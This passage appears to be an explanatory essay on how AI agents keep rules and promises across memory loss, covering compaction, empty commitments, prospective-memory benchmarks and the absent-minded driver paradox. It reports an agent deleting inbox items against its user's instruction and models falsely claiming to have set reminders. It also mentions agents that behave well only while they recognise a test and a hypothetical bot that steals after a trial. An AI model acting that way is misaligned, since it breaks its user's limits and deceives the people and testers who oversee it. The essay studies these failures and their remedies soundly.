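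Users often can't edit the system message, but OpenClaw's users can write rules in files that the harness reads. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide by an OpenClaw maintainer, says that rules in two of these files survive compaction, unlike instructions typed in conversation. Yue's agent told her afterwards that it had saved her instruction to its memory as a hard rule.

These remedies keep the rule in the agent's context, but they don't make the agent obey it, as the 13 inbox failures show. The same guide warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and also recommends permission gates. Such a gate is a monitor, like the one that keeps an adviser out of a competitor's files. It could block each deletion until Yue approved it.

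### Why saving the rule does not save the tally

Chen's spending rule forbids any single purchase above $100, so the agent can follow it by checking the price. Suppose the rule were a cap of $100 a month instead. The agent buys a chair for $60, and the next summary includes the purchase but not the price. Pinning would preserve "spend at most $100 a month" word for word, but the agent would no longer know that it has $40 left. Pinning the $40 figure would help only until the next purchase made it wrong.

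Approvals cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues' small model copies instructions that are meant to last and skips those that apply only to the current task. It should therefore save "don't delete anything until I approve", but it might skip "go ahead and delete those ten". If the next summary also leaves out the approval, the agent has to ask again, which is a nuisance but safe. With a duty such as "send the invoice once", an agent that can't remember whether it has sent the invoice has no safe guess, because it could end up sending it twice or not at all.

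A list that only grows also can't record that a rule has ended. If Yue told the agent to wait for her approval and later said it no longer needed to, the list could contain both instructions without showing which one applies. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents with append-only memories did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed, whereas removing contradicted entries kept agents accurate.

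A tally therefore needs something that updates it after every relevant event. Anthropic's documentation gives an example that limits the total tokens an agent may use. An ordinary program pauses the agent after each compaction and adds one to a counter. If compaction happens every 100,000 tokens and the limit is 3 million, the program can end the task after about 30 compactions. The counter takes 5 bits, and it can't be lost when the agent's history is summarised because it is a variable in the program.

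## Agents that start each session afresh

Compaction leaves an agent with a summary of its past, but many chatbots start each session with only their standing instructions, so a promise made yesterday is lost unless something outside the chatbot has stored it. Economists studied an extreme form of this problem long before such chatbots existed. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home. To get home, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, and if he passes both he must spend the night at a motel. Getting home is worth 4 to him, the motel 1 and the first exit 0. He can't tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

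### What one bit is worth to the driver

Without memory or chance, the driver has to do the same thing at both exits. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1, so his best fixed plan takes him to the motel. He does better if he can randomise. If he continues past each exit with probability $p$, his average payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest when $p$ is 2/3.

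| What the driver has | Best plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No memory and no way to randomise | Never exit | 1 |
| A way to randomise | Exit with probability 1/3 | 4/3 |
| One bit of memory | Pass one exit, then take the next | 4 |

Piccione and Rubinstein define *absentmindedness* as being unable to tell whether one has been in the same situation before. They prove that, in a one-person decision problem, randomising at each step can beat every fixed plan only if the person is absentminded. Ordinary forgetting, such as losing track of which way one turned, does not give randomising this advantage.

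*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) divides the best payoff with memory by the best payoff without it. For the driver, this ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3, but it can be far larger. In one of the paper's examples, a player forgets everything after each round and wins only if he chooses left for the first half of the rounds and right for the second half. With ten rounds, his best strategy is to toss a coin every round, which wins on average once in 1,024 games. If he could count to five, which takes six memory states, he would always win.

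Forgetting can also help an agent if other people know that it forgets. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that Alice can try out before she trusts it with her money. A bot that remembers the trial will behave well until the trial ends and then steal her money. Alice can foresee this, so she never starts. A bot that can't tell the trial from the real thing has a reason to behave well both times, because if it cheats it may get caught during the trial. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, point out that safety tests of AI agents rely on something similar. An agent that can recognise a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so testers need it to forget whether it has already been tested.

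### Should the driver change his mind on the road?

Suppose the driver can't randomise and has decided never to exit. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one. Exiting would then be worth 2 on average (0 at the first exit and 4 at the second), more than the 1 he expects from his plan. He now wants to exit, although he has learned nothing new, since he knew at the bar that he would reach an exit. But if he is someone who exits, he would have left at the first exit, so he must be there now, and leaving there is the worst thing he can do.

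Randomising doesn't remove the problem. If he exits with probability 1/3, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so whenever he is at an exit, the chance that it is the first is $1/(1 + 2/3)$, or 3/5. Given that belief, if he could choose a new probability for this exit and any later one, he would choose 2/3. But a driver who exited with probability 2/3 would reach the second exit less often, so his belief would have to change too. The only plan he would still choose, given the belief it produces, is to exit with probability 5/9. Its average payoff, judged from the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 1.33 from his original plan.

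Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. In their view the driver can decide only what to do at the exit he has reached, and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to follow his original plan there. Exiting now is worth

$$\tfrac35 \times 0 + \tfrac25 \times 4 = 1.6.$$

If he continues from the first exit, he can expect $\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 2$, and if he continues from the second he gets 1, so continuing is worth

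$$\tfrac35 \times 2 + \tfrac25 \times 1 = 1.6.$$

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to this and other responses in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*. They accept that the assumption removes the conflict but see no reason why it must be the right one. They ask why a driver should think that changing his act now tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They say they are "still confused" about the paradox's resolution, although their original paper calls commitment to the plan made at the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

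Some bad plans also pass the test of changing one act at a time. Suppose someone chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. She scores 2 for two rights, 1 for two lefts and 0 for one of each. If she plans two lefts, she can't gain by changing either choice alone, so the worse plan passes. Tewolde and colleagues nevertheless search for plans that pass this test, because finding the best plan is NP-hard and a commercial solver failed on all but tiny problems.

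The test comes from causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) extend the idea to problems in which other parties predict or resemble the agent. They show that if the other parties' behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's plan, causal decision theory can still accept the best advance plan, given suitable beliefs about where the agent is. If their behaviour can change abruptly, no reasonable set of beliefs always works.

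For software, the practical answer seems clearer than the philosophical one. The same program runs at both exits, so a routine for revising the plan would run at both. A designer comparing the averages would keep the original plan, which yields 4/3, because revising it yields 32/27. That difference is less than a sixth of a point, while one bit of memory would raise the average by more than two and a half. Piccione and Rubinstein rule this out by assuming that the driver may not use any external device to keep track of the exits.

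### Reminders that nobody will send

A chatbot that promises a reminder for tomorrow may not be running tomorrow. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise an *empty commitment* if the agent would have to keep it after the current turn but has no tool or other mechanism for doing that. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. An empty commitment has a debtor and a creditor like any other commitment, but the debtor can never fulfil it. Anyone who knows how the agent is set up can tell this as soon as the agent makes the promise.

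A promise is empty if the agent has no way to keep it. For example, the agent may offer to email a summary when it can't send email, promise to do something later when it won't be running then and can't schedule anything, or promise that a colleague will call when it has no way to ask one. If a suitable tool exists, the agent must still *anchor* the promise by calling the tool in the same turn. Tang and colleagues count unanchored promises as failures, along with false claims such as "Reminder set" when the agent has set nothing.

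Researchers gave four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". They varied the tools and at first did not tell the models whether they would run again.

| Tools | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and notes that last between sessions | 28.8% |
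| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, models made an empty commitment in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have done something in another 8.7%. In 41.2%, they honestly declined or explained how the user could do the task herself. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its responses without tools, though it was also the judge and so graded its own replies.

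The 45.9% figure is probably too high. Two people who labelled a sample of the responses disagreed with about three in ten of the failures that the automatic checker had flagged. Removing all such cases still leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on what people ask for. More than half of the requests came from handwritten templates, and across two versions of the chatbot these failed about twice as often as real voice-assistant commands (51.7% compared with 26.2%). Requests to remember something for next time failed 82% of the time.

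Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the small models. The first added a few facts to the instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second replaced these facts with orders to call the right tool or say plainly that the task was impossible. In the third, the checker read each finished reply, and the model had to rewrite any that failed. The table shows changes in percentage points.

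| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Wrongful refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give orders | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A refusal is wrongful if the model could have done what was asked. Without tools, the model can't fulfil any of these requests, so no refusal is wrongful. Telling the model the facts helps in this case because they show that it can't keep the promise. With a scheduler, telling it the facts makes no difference, since a model that has been told it won't be running tomorrow may still fail to schedule the reminder today.

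Rewriting has the best figures, but it changes only the reply's wording. The user learns that she needs to set her own alarm, which is much better than waiting for a reminder that never comes, but the agent still hasn't used its scheduler. When a scheduler was available, the small models failed to make the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.2%, partly because it often asked a question before promising anything. Tang and colleagues checked only that the agent had called a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would count as a success.

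### Acting at the right later moment

A scheduler can start an agent at nine o'clock, but many promises depend on an event rather than a time. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment *prospective memory*. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it by putting language-model agents through a simulated week of 80 steps, adapted from a board game psychologists use with people. At each step the agent picks an everyday activity and decides whether any of 81 postponed tasks is due. It might have to take medication at 21:00, or book an appointment once a slot opens. Some tasks change or end during the week, and the list of possible actions includes decoys. The agent can't see the clock, its email or nine other sources of information unless it asks for them.

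The score penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. If an agent takes $TP$ actions when they are due, takes $FP$ that aren't due and misses $FN$ that are, it scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

An agent that did 50 of 81 tasks on time and took 20 wrong actions would score 100/151, or 66%, which is close to the best result of any method. The best score was 65.1%, for agents that could choose to switch on a periodic reminder to check the hidden sources. Agents that kept a to-do list scored 62.8% and raised fewer false alarms than any other competitive set-up.

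Automatic nudges every 30 simulated minutes did best on tasks that depended on hidden sources other than the clock, but the agents still completed only 15.8% of them. The nudges also led the agents to take many actions that weren't due, and the overall score fell to 57.8%. A to-do list records what an agent has promised but not whether an appointment slot has opened. The agent has to check for that itself and avoid acting too soon.

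*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that treats these as separate jobs. Suppose a user asks an agent to share some slides once her boss has approved them. The system stores the goal, the condition and a link to her request. When a discussion about revisions arrives, the system retrieves the intention, compares the condition with the new message, and waits. When the approval arrives, the agent shares the slides, and the system removes the intention so that the agent doesn't share them again. The system can also ask for missing information or drop an intention that the user has withdrawn.

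On PM-Bench this raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.52 to 0.76. A system that only retrieved relevant past text reached 0.66, and the strongest rival reached 0.73. Much of the gain therefore comes from having any good memory, and a smaller part from this design. The design removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted, even if the action failed. If the email with the slides bounced, nothing would prompt the agent to try again unless it noticed the failure and formed a new intention.

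In the simulated week, the agent runs at every step. Both studies therefore test what an agent does when it has a chance to act, while Tang and colleagues ask whether it will have that chance.

### What has to survive the break

An agent that stops and starts again needs some information from before the break, and Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, measure how much. They imagine cutting a task in two at some step $t$ and count the classes of equivalent histories before the cut, judging them only by the answers that the remaining work requires. If there are $N_t$ classes, the *Execution Information Requirement* is

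$$\text{EIR}_t = \log_2 N_t \text{ bits}.$$

What an agent must carry into a new session is its minimal memory, measured at a single moment. In one example, an agent has been investigating a bug in how a program handles time zones. It now only has to name the file to edit and say which of two date formats the program should return. Six different investigations lead to four possible pairs of answers, so the agent must carry over 2 bits and can forget everything else it read. In the absent-minded driver problem, the driver must carry 1 bit from one exit to the next.

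The end of a session is a cut of this kind. Anything the next session can open, such as a file or a database, helps meet the requirement. Information that arrives separately, such as the original task description, doesn't have to be carried over. If the storage holds fewer bits than required, no agent, however capable, can guarantee success.

Mehrotra and colleagues also built LACUNA, a set of artificial tasks in which they control exactly which earlier results an agent can see. In one task, the agent alternates between storing values and recalling them. It may need up to eight values but sees only the latest four. They compared three conditions across four models for cases where the agent had to recall a value it couldn't see.

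| Added to the agent's text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The missing value | 100% |
| An irrelevant value of the same length | 0% |
| Nothing | 11.3% |

The irrelevant value was just as long, so the missing information must have corrected the answers. The effect is smaller when the answer may not depend on the missing value. When the task was to find the largest of several numbers, the agents were right 64% of the time without the missing value, because the answer often depended on a number they could still see.

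A single missing input can also make later answers wrong, even if the agent does those later steps correctly. In one run of a 64-step addition task, 19 errors occurred at steps where an input was missing, and another 26 at later steps that used those wrong answers. None came from faulty arithmetic.

An agent with enough memory can still fail if its memory drops results it still needs. Each step of the addition task uses two of the latest 16 results, and the agent learns which two only when the step arrives, so it must keep all 16. For four-digit numbers, that takes about 213 bits. Mehrotra and colleagues gave the agent room for exactly 16 results. When the software kept the latest 16, the agent scored 0.934. When the software instead discarded whichever result had gone unused for longest, a common rule in computing, the score fell to 0.410. That rule can discard a result the agent hasn't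 needed yet and keep one it used recently but can never need again. Restoring the missing results brought the score back to 0.934.

With the same discarding rule, storing results under labels instead of in free text raised accuracy by 26 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. Labels would probably also help an agent in a later session find one promise among many.

An agent can sometimes recompute what it has lost, but this takes a lot of computation if each lost result depends on others. In one set of heavily branching tasks, rebuilding a result took about 45 calculations on average if the agent kept the intermediate results, and about 11 billion if it didn't. In 88 attempts at rebuilding a result, models succeeded 69 times, always with the fewest possible look-ups, and stopped too soon in the other 19.

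These tasks are artificial, and the link is much weaker in real work. Mehrotra and colleagues analysed 3,592 runs of OpenHands, a software-writing agent. After they controlled for the length and difficulty of the task, runs that needed more information at their peak did not fail significantly more often. Their experiments show that missing information can cause failures, but not how many failures it causes in real work.

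### When the surroundings can remember

The driver could move a coin from one cup holder to the other as he passes the first exit. At the next exit, he could look at the coin to tell that he had already passed one. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) call an observation an *artifact* if it proves that the agent made a particular other observation earlier. Their example is a reader who folds the corner of a page when she stops. In their model, she sees a folded page only after seeing the same page unfolded, so when she sees the fold, she can conclude that she has seen that page before.

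They prove that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one observation from it without losing any information about what it will observe next. With $H$ for the history, $H'$ for the shortened version and $O_{t+1}$ for the next observation, the theorem reads

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H'),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The idea is that the fold already implies the earlier observation, so the agent doesn't need to store both.

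The theorem counts observations, not memory states, so it doesn't always reduce the memory an agent needs. If a rule doesn't depend on the dropped observation, a good summary would have left that observation out anyway. A missing artifact also doesn't always prove that an event didn't happen. A copy of an invoice in the "sent" folder shows that the agent sent it, but an empty folder shows that it didn't only if every sent message leaves a copy and nobody deletes any. An agent that has promised to send the invoice exactly once must be able to tell both when it has sent the invoice and when it hasn't.

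Martin and colleagues had simple learning agents search for a goal in a 13-by-13 grid, seeing only the cells around them. They measured an agent's memory by the number of values it could adjust while learning. Without markings, one type of agent needed at least 256 such values for each possible move to reach the goal. With the shortest path drawn on the floor, agents with far fewer values also reached it reliably. Random paths and landmarks helped in some cases too, so the agents weren't simply following a line to the goal.

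But the experimenters drew those paths, so the paths held no record of what the agent had done. The version in which the agent left a slowly fading trail is a better test of memory. In that version, an agent with 256 values per move did at least as well as a larger one without a trail, though nobody had rewarded it for leaving or using the trail. The evidence was weaker at the next size up. In all these tests, an agent of this type with fewer values also saw a smaller area, so it is harder to tell how much of the difference is due to memory.

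The trail shows where the agent has been but not which way it was going. It would be enough for someone who had promised to return by the same route, but not for someone who had promised never to walk the same way twice in the same direction. A mark can replace the memory an agent needs to follow a rule only if it looks different after any two histories that the rule treats differently. The agent must also see the mark before acting and know what it means, and nobody else may change it. The driver's coin meets these conditions if he has no passengers who might move it and he remembers what it means.

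### What such an agent can truthfully promise

An agent without lasting memory can always promise what it will finish before its turn ends. If a user asks a chatbot with no scheduler to send her a summary tomorrow morning of an ongoing discussion, it can offer to write one now. She may not want that if she expects more messages overnight, so the agent should say that the summary will leave them out.

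A promise to act later needs both an external record and a trigger that starts the agent at the right moment. If the agent writes "remind her at 9" in a file but nothing starts it at 9, it won't send the reminder on time. Without the record, an agent started at 9 doesn't know why it is running. A scheduled task that contains the text of the reminder provides both. If a user asks the agent to remember her shellfish allergy, the software only has to save the allergy and load it at the start of each session, because her next message will be the trigger. If the trigger is an event, such as a boss's approval, something has to keep checking for it or notify the agent when it happens.

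An agent can keep some promises without any record of the past. A company's chatbot can follow "never recommend a competitor's product" in every session if the rule is in its standing instructions, because whether a reply complies doesn't depend on earlier ones. But if the company can edit those instructions, only the company can promise that the rule will still apply next month. Tewolde and colleagues also mention a medical system that screens possible blood donors and must delete what it learned about those it turns down. An agent that forgets everything keeps that promise automatically, as long as the software around it hasn't saved a copy.

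An agent can also promise a chance of success instead of a result, as a robot can with an unreliable coffee machine. Without a coin to move or some other way to mark the exits, the driver can't truthfully promise to be home tonight. He can promise a one-in-four chance by continuing past each exit with probability 1/2, which is the best chance any plan without memory can give him. The plan with the highest average payoff gets him home slightly less often, two times in nine, because the average also includes the payoff for ending up at the motel.
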